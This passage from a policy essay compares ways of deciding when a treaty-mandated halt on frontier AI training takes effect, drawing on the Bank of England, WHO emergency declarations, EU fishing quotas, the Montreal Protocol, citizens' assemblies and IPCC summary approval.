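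### The Bank of England as a model

The *Bank of England Act 1998* shows how a government can delegate a decision without giving up control of its purpose. The Act made price stability the Bank's main objective in monetary policy and required the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, to define price stability at least once a year. A nine-member Monetary Policy Committee would decide how to achieve it, mainly by setting interest rates. The Treasury lost its ordinary power to give the Bank orders on monetary policy. In a 2025 paper, the Bank of England called the government's regular instructions a critical factor in the system's success.

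Politicians had some influence over the committee. Under the Act as Parliament first passed it, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who heads the Treasury, appointed four of the nine members, and the Crown, acting on ministers' advice, appointed the Governor and two deputies. The Governor chose the other two after consulting the Chancellor. According to the Bank of England's account of the Act, a Treasury official could attend meetings and speak, but not vote. The members' independence came mainly from the rule that nobody could tell them how to vote.

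The Bank also had to announce the committee's decisions as soon as practicable, publish minutes within six weeks showing how each member voted, and normally report every three months on those decisions and on inflation. A group of the Bank's directors reviewed whether the committee was collecting the information it needed. The Bank could require banks and other financial firms to hand over relevant information, a power an AI panel would need over developers.

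Ministers kept the power to overrule the experts in an emergency, but only in public and for a short time. After consulting the Governor, the Treasury may give the Bank orders on monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. It must put the order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months even if they do.

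A treaty could copy most of this. Governments would review the acceptable level of risk every year. The panel would decide whether a model exceeded that level, but would not choose the level itself. Governments could overrule the panel only by a public vote.

### Where the comparison fails

People can judge a central bank by its results. The Bank of England's committee sets interest rates several times a year, and statisticians publish inflation figures every month. A panel on AI might find that the condition for a halt had been met once in ten years, or never. If a halt worked, nobody would see the disaster it had prevented. The panel would have to earn credibility in some other way, such as through its record on forecasts that people can check.

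A central bank can also move in small steps. If it raises interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point and that proves a mistake, it can reverse the change at its next meeting. An AI panel could not make such a small correction if its finding stopped all frontier training. The institutes' power to pause a single model is easier to defend because it is closer to a central bank's decision.

National security is a bigger difference. The evidence for a halt might include a new way to attack computer networks, which the panel could not safely publish. The public would then see the vote but not the reasons for it. Governments have been willing to let experts set interest rates, but they may see advanced AI as a source of military strength, and a halt could affect their position against a rival.

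The Bank's independence also depends on a parliament that can change the law if it dislikes the results. A treaty panel would answer to several governments with different interests, and no common legislature could correct it. The time-inconsistency argument is also weaker for such a panel, because it applies to a government that would be better off, by its own standards, if it could keep its promise. Country B, which would halt only above 10%, might gain only a limit on its rivals from a panel that halted at 3%.

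### Objections and replies

Critics of letting experts decide can fairly ask who would be accountable for a halt. Voters could not remove the panel, although its finding might put people out of work and delay useful medical research. A defender can reply that elected governments would choose the condition for a halt, review it and keep an emergency override. That reply works for a condition such as "a chance above 3%", but not for "unacceptable risk", because the panel would then be making a political choice that nobody had elected it to make.

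States may also refuse to sign. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states would join only if an agreement suited their security and economic interests, and say that the political will for one does not yet exist. One argument for signing is that a binding panel would also restrain a state's rivals. The United States might accept a finding against an American company if that were necessary to stop a Chinese one. But this argument would persuade both governments only if each feared its rival's models more than it valued its own. Giving both a veto might persuade them to sign, but either could then block a halt to its own development, and would probably do so in the cases that mattered most.

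Strict rules on leaving have a similar drawback. Under the *Tentative Draft*, a state could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips before leaving. That would discourage a government from withdrawing to escape a pause, but it might also discourage it from joining. Drafters who want both powers to take part may have to give experts less authority, for example by letting them halt training for 30 days while governments decide what to do next.

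Another objection is that political pressure would move from ministers to the experts. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* reports that about 10% of 118 central banks came under political pressure in an average year during the 2010s, including some with strong legal independence. Governments that have just made a bank independent may also try to regain control through appointments, which economists call the *seesaw effect*. Defenders of delegation can reply that advisers face pressure too, and that secure terms and funding make it easier to resist. Both points are true, but there is more reason to pressure a panel that can stop an industry than one that can only advise.

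The MIRI drafts protect the Director-General only in part. In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China would apparently both have to agree to dismiss the Director-General, so neither could do it alone. But the four-year term is renewable once, and renewal also requires both governments' agreement. A Director-General who wanted a second term would have a reason not to offend either. A longer, non-renewable term would remove that incentive.

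Even without outside pressure, experts might become reluctant to report high estimates. A scientist who would readily report a 4% risk in an advisory paper might hesitate if any figure above 3% stopped the industry. The panel could respond by publishing estimates regularly, including when no halt is likely. A panel that had reported 2.5%, 2.8% and 2.9% would have to explain publicly why its next estimate fell to 2.4% just after a company released a much more capable model.

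### Signs that the design is failing

Some warning signs would appear before a halt was due. Judging by central banking, they would include dismissals before the end of a term, which SUERF reports in many countries, and political appointments soon after a body becomes independent. A rise in private meetings between ministers and panel members would be another. A treaty could require both sides to publish a list of their contacts with each other, so that outsiders would not have to wait decades for archives, as Drechsel did.

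If each country's safety institute kept clearing its own companies' models while foreign institutes raised concerns about them, the institutes would probably be protecting national interests. Outsiders could check this more easily if two institutes from rival countries tested the same model independently before either saw the other's result. It would also be worrying if governments raised the permitted level of risk just as a model approached it, or if the panel repeatedly asked for more tests when its estimate came close to the limit.

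AI companies' spending would show whether they expected the treaty to be enforced. Economists can learn from wage agreements and bond prices whether people expect a central bank to control inflation. Loans, electricity contracts and insurance for data centres would provide similar evidence about a halt. If lenders charged nothing extra for the risk of a halt while the panel's estimates were rising, they would probably expect governments to block it. Their loans would also pay for more data centres, which would make a halt more expensive when the panel called for one.

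## Letting governments or accountable officials decide on expert advice

In an assess-only design, training continues until governments, or an official answerable to them, act on the experts' finding. Nobody has tried this in an AI treaty, but governments have spent decades deciding whether to act on expert advice about epidemics, fishing and the ozone layer. They followed most of the advice on ozone but ignored much of the advice on fishing.

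### Health emergencies

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties. The declaration requires an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Member states elect the Director-General to a five-year term, so an accountable official makes the decision rather than governments themselves.

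The Director-General first asks a committee of outside experts for advice. According to his 2022 statement, reprinted by Disabled World, the treaty requires him to consider that advice along with four other things: information from the affected countries, the treaty's own criteria, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health and to international travel and trade.

The committee on COVID-19 split about evenly when it first met on 22 January 2020, and it was still divided the next day. Several members thought it too early for a declaration, given what WHO's statement called the "restrictive and binary nature" of declaring an emergency. WHO knew of about 580 confirmed cases at that point, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency. By 30 January WHO knew of nearly 8,000 cases and almost the whole committee was in favour, and Tedros declared an emergency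 that day. An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO's member states concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January.

Tedros treated a divided committee differently in 2022, when mpox, then called monkeypox, was spreading outside Africa. In June the committee advised against a declaration, and he accepted the advice. Fortune (2022) reported that three members had favoured a declaration and 11 had opposed it. Cases then rose from about 3,000 in 47 countries to more than 16,000 in 75. On 21 July six members favoured a declaration and nine opposed it, according to GDN Online. Two days later Tedros declared an emergency anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support. He said he had acted as a tie-breaker, although the committee was not evenly split. Its role is only advisory, and WHO (2022) recorded the result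 as a failure to reach consensus.

| Committee meeting | Committee's view | Director-General's decision |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, 22–23 January 2020 | Divided, about evenly at first | No emergency |
| COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | Nearly all in favour | Emergency |
| Mpox, 23 June 2022 | 3 for, 11 against | No emergency |
| Mpox, 21 July 2022 | 6 for, 9 against | Emergency, two days later |
| Mpox, 14 August 2024 | In favour | Emergency, the same day |

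The reasons members gave in July 2022 help explain why Tedros could overrule the majority. According to the World Economic Forum's *Monkeypox* (2022), those in favour argued that the outbreak met the treaty's definition of an emergency. Some of those against argued that most patients had mild symptoms and that cases were not growing exponentially. But they also feared that a declaration would stigmatise gay men and create demand for vaccines among people who did not need them. These fears were about the effects of declaring an emergency, on which epidemiologists have no special authority. WHO had asked its experts about the decision as well as the facts, so their nine-to-six vote did not show how many thought the criteria were met.

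An AI treaty that copied this system should ask its panel a narrower question and specify what happens when the panel is divided. WHO's rules have no default for a divided committee. One split in 2020 led to no declaration, while another in 2022 led to one. Either default would be defensible for AI, but companies and governments should know beforehand which one applies.

The system can be very fast when the committee agrees. In 2024 the committee met and Tedros declared a second mpox emergency on the same day, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*. The committee unanimously advised in June 2025 that the emergency should continue, and Tedros declared it over that September.

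Amendments to the regulations that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General also declares after hearing a committee. The new level does little to address the concern of the members who found the choice too binary in January 2020, because they wanted a level milder than an emergency. A treaty on AI could avoid the same difficulty by including a lesser step, such as pausing one model while tests continue.

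The comparison is weakest on consequences. A WHO declaration draws attention and may help to raise money, but the accompanying recommendations are not binding. On 30 January 2020 WHO advised against restricting travel, and the next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. An official who could order data centres to close would face far more pressure than Tedros did.

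WHO faces pressure from both sides even though its power is limited. Critics have often accused it of reacting too slowly, the head of the American Public Health Association told Fortune (2022). During the West African Ebola epidemic in 2014, senior staff discussed declaring an emergency two months before WHO did so, and worried that a declaration might anger the affected governments, according to emails obtained by the Associated Press. But when the 2009 swine flu pandemic proved mild, European parliamentarians accused WHO of exaggerating the danger.

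### Fishing quotas

European Union fisheries ministers decide every year how much fish their fleets may catch. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, estimates the size of each stock and advises on a catch. The usual aim is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that can be taken indefinitely. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a limit, and the ministers then negotiate the final figures, usually in December. According to Saving Seafood's *European fisheries ministers strike deal on 2026 catch limits* (2025), the 2025 meeting took two days, and ministers tried to balance the science with social and economic considerations.

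*Landing the Blame* (2016), by Griffin Carpenter and colleagues, compared the limits for 2001 to 2015 with the scientific advice. In an average year, ministers set about seven in ten limits above what scientists had advised, and the limits exceeded the advice by about 20% overall. The gap narrowed over the period.

The effect of catching a fifth more fish than advised can build up over the years. If a hypothetical stock of 100,000 tonnes grows by 20% a year, an annual catch of 20,000 tonnes keeps it the same size. If ministers allow 24,000 tonnes every year instead, only about 70,000 tonnes remain after five years, and the sustainable catch has fallen to about 14,000. Ministers who exceed the advice to protect their fishing industry are therefore also reducing its income. In *Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas*, Carpenter estimated that well-managed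 EU waters would bring in an extra €1.6 billion a year and support more than 20,000 new jobs.

Ministers have an understandable reason to raise catch limits. Each country receives a fixed share of most stocks, so a minister who wants more fish for the home fleet has to raise the limit for everybody. The other ministers' fleets also gain that year, and the losses come later, perhaps under other ministers. Campaigners at Seas At Risk cited the Celtic Sea, where ministers allowed a high accidental catch of cod so that trawlers fishing for other species could keep working.

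A 2013 reform required sustainable catch limits for all stocks by 2020. Ministers have since moved closer to the scientific advice in some waters. The European Commission (2025) reports that 81% of the 2026 limits in the Atlantic and the straits between Denmark, Norway and Sweden were in line with the advice. That figure is not directly comparable with Carpenter's because it covers a different set of stocks. The UK now negotiates for itself, and its record is worse. The Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation charity, reports that 66% of UK limits were above scientific advice in 2020, 54% in 2025 and 58% in 2026.

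A legal duty does not guarantee that officials will act either. France, Italy and Spain had to end overfishing in the western Mediterranean by 2025, but ministers kept the number of fishing days unchanged for that year, as World Fishing's *EU fishing limits will not end overfishing* reported. At the time, official assessments found that 55% of the region's stocks were overfished.

Fish stocks shared by several countries are the closest parallel to the situation under an AI treaty. ICES advised a 77% cut in the mackerel catch for 2026 because the stock had fallen below the minimum sustainable level. The EU proposed following this advice. Members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, through which the coastal states negotiate, did not need to dispute the science to oppose the proposal, and most opposed it, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway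 over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025).

Ministers could weaken a halt in similar ways, even though they can't set one 20% too high. Suppose the council in the invented case receives a finding that the condition is met. One government proposes a halt of 45 days instead of 90. Another wants a higher compute threshold, which would exempt its largest company, and a third wants to let any run that is already 80% complete finish. The council could accept all three proposals and announce that it had followed the panel's advice. A treaty that fixes the length and scope of the halt in advance leaves ministers less to bargain over.

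Ministers who follow scientific advice exactly may still allow too much fishing. GEOMAR's *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025) describes a study in the journal *Science* by researchers at GEOMAR, a German ocean research centre, and Kiel University, who found that official estimates of fish stocks were systematically too high. The researchers want quotas set independently of national interests, which would move fisheries towards an expert-decision design. That would reduce political influence on quotas but would not correct the estimates, which need better methods and data. An AI panel that relied on developers for its data could make similar errors, and a council that ignored the panel's advice would make them harder to discover.

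### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence that governments can follow expert advice when that means phasing out an industry's product. The treaty controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays and cleaned electronics. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared every spring.

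The treaty requires its parties to reassess the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. There are now three panels, which cover atmospheric science, effects on health and the environment, and technology and economics. Governments decide how to respond once the reports are written, but they do not approve them line by line, as they do with the IPCC's summaries.

Under an unusual voting rule, parties can tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers without new ratification. This "adjustment" binds every party, normally after six months. Parties must first seek consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An outvoted government must comply or leave the treaty. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states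 that ratify it.

The parties used these powers quickly. In 1987 they agreed to halve the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, after the first panel reports, they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty controls. In its 2022 assessment, the scientific panel expected the ozone over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level by about 2066.

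The economics probably did more than the voting rule to produce this record. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites American government estimates that the treaty's benefits to the United States were $3,575 billion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, and its costs $21 billion. In the earlier formula, C/L was therefore 21/3,575, so the treaty was worthwhile if the chance that the scientists were right was above about 0.6%. If the United States had cut its CFCs alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion, and the threshold about 1.5%.

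Costs were low because substitutes became available for most uses. A few large chemical companies made most CFCs, and some could also make the replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed controls for years. It began supporting international limits in 1986, partly because it feared that the United States would otherwise regulate alone and leave foreign rivals unregulated. In 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the technology panel much of the credit for the later cuts, because engineers on the panel from companies that used the chemicals worked out how to replace them.

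Governments complied less where substitutes were poor. Farmers used methyl bromide, another ozone-destroying gas, to kill pests in soil, and richer countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005. American strawberry and tomato growers said the alternatives did not work well enough. The parties granted exemptions that let the United States use more than a third of its 1991 amount in 2005.

Frontier AI has some of the same advantages. It has few producers, and in September 2026 several of their leaders said they would accept a slower pace if their rivals did too, much as DuPont had wanted limits that bound everyone. But DuPont had something else to sell, while an AI company that stopped frontier training would have only its existing models and narrower new ones, which would not replace the product investors are paying for. A country that halted alone might gain very little, since another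 could build the dangerous model. Its *e*, the chance that a halt works, could be close to zero, whereas the United States could expect over a third of the benefits from cutting CFCs by itself.

Scientists could also check compliance by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action. Air monitoring can't detect an illegal AI training run, though inspectors can count AI chips.

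A drafter can copy the Montreal Protocol's adjustment rule. Governments would still make the decision, but no single government could block it, and none would need its parliament to ratify each change. But the United States and China might refuse to join a treaty in which others could outvote them. The protocol's parties have always agreed on adjustments without a vote, though the possibility of a vote gives a reluctant government a reason to negotiate.

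### The case for a political decision

People who would be harmed by a halt have a claim to some say in the decision, which they usually get by voting for a government. Mackenzie Austin makes this argument against the present arrangement in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), objecting that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions about AI in private, without political accountability. She wants institutions that are representative, transparent and accountable. A panel of scientists with power over a whole industry would also have trouble meeting that standard.

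Governments can also offset the losses their decisions cause. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol set up a fund to help developing countries replace CFCs, and those countries probably would not have accepted the cuts without it. An AI council could compensate workers, lend to companies with idle data centres or promise poorer states access to safe models. A panel has no budget for this, so it could only choose between a halt without compensation and no halt.

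Intelligence services and diplomats also have some evidence about whether states outside the treaty would keep training AI models and what a rival might do with a lead. Their judgments may be wrong, but they would not share much of this evidence with an international panel.

The argument from consent depends on governments doing roughly what their people want, which is doubtful on AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Between 55% and 77% of American adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending on the wording. In another poll, which Austin cites, 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown, and the president told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins".

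These polls weaken the claim that leaving activation to governments gives the public control of it. That claim is weaker still in China, where voters cannot remove the government. The polls do not show that Americans would support a treaty halt. Few of the people who want AI to slow down have had to weigh that against losing a job or letting China take the lead, and many of them voted for the president for other reasons. A vote by governments does provide consent between states, which matters because states have to enforce the halt.

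### Delay, blame and industry pressure

Political leaders also have reasons to avoid a halt they believe is justified. Voters would see the closed data centres but not the accident the halt prevented, and they would not blame leaders who waited if nothing went wrong. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found a similar pattern in American elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although each dollar spent on preparation prevented an estimated $15 of later damage.

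Expert advice can help ministers avoid blame. A minister who does not want to act can ask for more tests and say that the science is not ready, and one who does act can say that the experts left no choice. The panel should therefore publish its finding before governments meet, and the finding should answer the question set in the treaty. Governments should then have to vote on it openly by a deadline. Ministers could still vote against a halt, but they could not credibly claim that the panel had been unable to decide.

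Industry pressure is hardest to resist when the industry is concentrated and faces immediate costs, as in both fishing and AI. Trump hosted the heads of several AI firms for lunch at the White House about two weeks after he rejected a slowdown. This does not show that they changed his mind, because he had already stated his position and some of them had called for a slower pace themselves. But the people an uncontrolled model might kill are spread across the world, and many cannot vote in either of the countries where most frontier training happens.

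### Adding a citizens' assembly

One answer to this is to involve ordinary people directly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population. They hear from experts, discuss a question at length and make recommendations.

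Landemore and Tang begin by comparing the race between the United States and China to a *stag hunt*, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, hunters who stay together catch a stag, which feeds everybody for days. A hunter who breaks away catches a hare, a small but certain meal, and the others lose the stag. Nobody prefers the hare, but people take it when they stop trusting each other.

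Suppose each country gets a payoff of 4 if both slow down, 2 if it races, whatever the other does, and 0 if it slows down alone. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q* expects 4*q* from slowing down and 2 from racing, so it should slow down if *q* is above one half. Better information about the rival can therefore be enough to produce cooperation. Now suppose racing against a rival that has slowed down yields 5, because the lead is so valuable. Racing then has the higher expected payoff at any value of *q*, so more trust in the rival will not produce cooperation.

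Landemore and Tang argue that countries in a stag hunt need a way to verify each other's conduct and a witness they all believe. Independent evaluators inside the companies could provide some of the verification. But evaluators hired by the companies to apply the companies' own risk thresholds would not reassure a rival government. An assembly that belongs to no government might be a more credible witness. This part of the argument depends on how leaders see the payoffs, and Trump's remark about winning suggests that he sees them as closer to the second set of numbers.

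The assembly has advantages. Its members would not be seeking re-election or a job in the AI industry, and choosing them by lottery makes it hard for anyone to pack the membership. It would also represent people who are left out of the present negotiations. If a 200-member assembly matched the world's population, about 36 members would come from India, 34 from China and only 8 from the United States. This makeup would give the assembly a strong claim to speak for humanity, but it would also give the US government a reason to reject it.

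The assembly's independence would be hard to secure. Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government, because they would have to go home afterwards. The people who choose the assembly's expert briefers and write its questions could influence the result without having a vote. Members drawn by lottery from many countries could not easily receive secret evidence.

Speed is also a problem for citizens' assemblies. In a recent assembly, 40 residents of Snohomish County in Washington State took three weekends to approve 35 recommendations on how the county should use AI, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. France's citizens' convention on climate took 150 people seven weekends. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that existing citizens' panels can reconvene very quickly, which would save the time needed to recruit and train members. Even so, a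 global panel would need translation and briefing before it could judge an unfamiliar model.

Landemore herself doubts there is time for the full process. In an earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, she proposed starting with a worldwide consultation through the big AI companies' chatbots, which could produce a draft statement of principles within months. People would then test the draft in online discussions with each other, and national assemblies, followed by a global one convened by the UN, could revise it. The result would not bind states. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners can invoke.

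The fast version gives up some of the independence that makes an assembly attractive, because the companies whose training might stop would run the consultation and their models would summarise the answers. Landemore acknowledges the difficulty and cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that AI models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries of a large survey. She wants people to check and correct the summaries, but doing so would bring back some of the delay.

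An assembly would be more useful before a crisis than during one. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could set the limits within which officials respond to an emergency, and later review whether the officials acted legitimately. Under a conditional treaty, an assembly could consider the question that divided Country A and Country B, whether a 1% or a 10% chance of catastrophe is too high. Its members would not need to know how to test a model, and they could deliberate for several months. The panel would later judge whether a particular model exceeded the acceptable level of risk, and governments would vote on the halt.

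Governments could still ignore the assembly's recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit the French climate convention's proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly through regulation. He then rejected some of them, and his government weakened others. The members met again in February 2021 and gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. A treaty could give an assembly more influence by applying its chosen risk level unless governments publicly voted for a different one.

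## Whether governments should approve the wording of the findings: the IPCC's experience

Governments that keep the decision on a halt may also want a say in the wording of the scientific finding that leads to it. The 195 member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) approve the wording of its summaries. Governments have done this since the early 1990s, and researchers have compared drafts with final texts, counted who asked for changes and watched some of the meetings.

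### How the IPCC writes a summary

The IPCC does no research of its own. Over a cycle of five to seven years, it assesses published studies in three reports, on the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to reduce emissions. A synthesis report then combines them. Each of the three can exceed 1,000 pages, so most readers see only its *summary for policymakers*, which is usually about 30 pages long. Governments and scientists produce it in five steps:

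1. Governments agree on an outline, with chapter titles and a list of topics.
2. Scientists write the chapters. Governments nominate them, but the IPCC's elected scientific leadership, the Bureau, makes the selection.
3. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second.
4. Governments send written comments on the draft summary, and the authors revise it.
5. Government delegates meet the authors in a plenary session, normally for about a week, and go through the summary sentence by sentence until nobody objects.

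Arguments over wording can begin with the outline. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on direct observation of IPCC meetings, reports that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed even the term "fossil fuel" at that stage.

In the plenary, where silence counts as agreement, a screen shows the draft sentence and delegates ask for changes. The authors judge whether each change is consistent with the chapters. If a few countries remain unhappy, they join the authors in a *huddle*, an informal talk at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many do, the chair sets up a *contact group*, a formal side meeting that can last for days. The plenary can then accept a compromise, delete the sentence, or record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes.

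Under the rules, a single government cannot block a sentence, because the others can keep it and note the objection. But delegates dislike seeing their country named in a summary, and when time is running out, they can finish sooner by deleting the sentence.

Governments do not check everything this closely. The IPCC has three terms for their endorsement:

- *Approval* applies to the summaries for policymakers. Governments discuss and agree on each line.
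- *Adoption* applies to the longer text of the synthesis report, which governments go through section by section.
- *Acceptance* applies to the full chapters. Governments confirm that these give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without discussing them line by line.

After the chapters are accepted, the authors may still change them to make them consistent with the approved summary, and must list the changes in writing. As a safeguard, the authors have already refused, during the plenary, any summary wording that the chapters do not support.

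### How much governments change

John Houghton, who co-chaired the physical science group in the early assessments, wrote in 2007 that nobody had changed any wording in the summaries for political or ideological reasons. Social scientists who have since studied the meetings mostly disagree, though they also find that many of the changes help.

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts that governments received with the final texts of eight summaries from 2007, 2013 and 2014. All eight grew, by between 17% and 53%. For the 2014 summary on impacts, the paper also classified 886 changes by purpose. IPCC authors made 598 of these, about two-thirds, before the plenary, mostly to improve clarity, scientific rigour or explanation. The other 288 were made during the plenary. Policy relevance rose from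 6% of the purposes before the plenary to 15% during it, while scientific rigour fell from 18% to 10%.

Politically sensitive passages often grew too. The text on cumulative emissions, which bears on how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit, nearly doubled in length in 2013. According to *Changing climate change*, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the text, but the IPCC authors had heard about the objections in advance and had prepared their chapter to withstand them.

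When delegates could not agree, they made cuts. They shortened a passage on international cooperation in the 2014 summary on reducing emissions from 677 words to 233, and they removed a box from that year's synthesis summary. The box concerned the article of the UN climate treaty that commits countries to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, which makes it the closest thing in these summaries to a finding on whether a treaty's condition has been met. Delegates had kept a box on the same article in the impacts summary a few months earlier, and had even lengthened it by a third, so agreement on the subject was possible. Mach and colleagues think the mood of a session and the skill of its chairs matter a good deal.

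Their study probably makes the process look somewhat better than it was. Christopher Field, a co-author, had co-chaired the group that wrote the impacts summary, and the team relied on inside knowledge to judge the purpose of each change. Counting words also cannot show whether a statement became weaker. In *The Politics of Approval*, Hughes (2024) found seven recorded attempts by Saudi Arabia to insert the word "unabated" during the 2022 session on reducing emissions, whose summary grew from 31 pages to 53. Adding "unabated" to a sentence about phasing out fossil fuels makes it one word longer but exempts any plant that captures its carbon.

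Governments also influence the text through their written comments. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) examines the 4,954 comments that governments submitted on the draft of the same 2022 summary. In a sample of 3,646, IPCC authors incorporated about 31%, and about 8% led to a deletion. Authors were more likely to accept comments from the government of the country where they worked. Direct pressure does not seem to be the reason, because authors employed by governments showed no such favouritism. Crippa and Bayer think academics have more to gain from favouring their government, since governments fund research and appoint scientific advisers. But the favouritism did not appear in their experiment, which randomly varied the nationality of the commenting government, so their explanation is still uncertain.

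The IPCC has 195 members, but its plenary does not represent them equally. Hughes counted the recorded interventions at the three main approval sessions of 2021 and 2022. The EU and its members made 24% of them, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. She estimates that about 30 countries take an active part. Many others send a single delegate, who cannot follow the plenary and a contact group at the same time.

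### What delegates cut in 2014

The most notorious session took place in Berlin in April 2014, when delegates met to approve the summary on reducing emissions. The authors had drafted figures that grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had changed. The 1992 UN climate treaty instead places the heavier duties on a fixed list of developed countries. Some countries outside that list had since become much richer and were emitting far more. Governments were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, so grouping countries by income could affect what each would have to do.

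The written comments had already revealed the dispute. Developed countries generally wanted more emphasis on present and future emissions, and developing countries wanted more on historical ones. A contact group met over three days and failed to agree. Opponents of grouping countries by income said openly that they worried negotiators would use the summary in the talks on the new agreement. The plenary then removed the figures, the related paragraphs and any reference to the parts of the full report that covered the subject.

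Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to draft the passage on international cooperation, complained in a letter to the IPCC's leaders, which he published on his blog with the missing text. He wrote that representatives in closed meetings "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances". When climate sceptics took up his complaint, he explained in Resources that he was criticising the effect of government approval on one section of the summary and did not object to the IPCC's work as a whole.

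Other authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science* and drew different lessons. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi wanted readers to pay more attention to the chapters and technical summaries, which governments do not edit line by line. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha argued against insulating the summary from politics and wanted scientists and governments to keep producing it together.

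Dubash and his colleagues have the better argument about charts. Science cannot settle whether to group countries by income, region or treaty status, and each choice makes some countries look responsible. Victor's remedy is still useful for climate policy, because anyone who wanted the missing figures could find the material in the full report. An AI treaty could not rely on it, because if delegates deleted the sentence that activates a halt, the halt would not start, even if the full report still contained the evidence for it.

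### The synthesis session of March 2023

Delegates met in Interlaken, Switzerland, in March 2023 to approve the summary of the IPCC's sixth synthesis report. Much of the draft came word for word from reports that the IPCC had already completed. The session still ended two days late after delegates had worked around the clock, according to *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the only news service with access to the talks.

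Some of the exchanges made the summary more complete. The draft gave figures for emissions since 1990, and India and five other countries asked for figures for earlier emissions too. The authors confirmed that both would be accurate. The final text therefore states that 58% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions between 1850 and 2019 came before 1990 and 42% came afterwards, and readers need both numbers to judge who is responsible for which emissions.

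Other requests made the text less direct. India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted to remove the words "carbon dioxide and methane" from a statement about the gases that have warmed the planet. After a small-group discussion, the gases and their contributions went into a footnote. Ecuador questioned the "high confidence" rating on a sentence about the speed of recent warming, and India asked to delete the whole sentence. The chair, Hoesung Lee, replied that such ratings were for the authors to decide, and the sentence stayed with a small change.

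Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* gives several more examples. The draft described solar and wind power as "cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". After Saudi Arabia objected, this became a statement that keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than replacing them. China tried to remove a sentence about how soon the world must cut carbon pollution by two-thirds, and settled for putting the information in a table. The United States tried to cut references to the shortage of money for climate action.

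Brazil and Argentina reportedly had text on the environmental effects of meat removed. That claim rests partly on comparing the final summary with a draft leaked in 2021, and the authors could have made some of the changes themselves in between. People who attended the session confirmed many of the findings to another reporter, but only anonymously. Argentina had certainly tried to change such text before. Crippa and Bayer's data include its request to replace "plant-based diets" with "low carbon options" in the 2022 summary, but the authors did not adopt that change in their revision.

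The delay also meant that many delegates from developing countries, who could not rebook their flights, left before the end. On the Saturday night, one delegate still there protested, close to tears, that the countries struggling most were the ones leaving. The session finished 49 hours late. IISD, which publishes the *Bulletin*, quoted a delegate who pointed out that approvals overrun every time.

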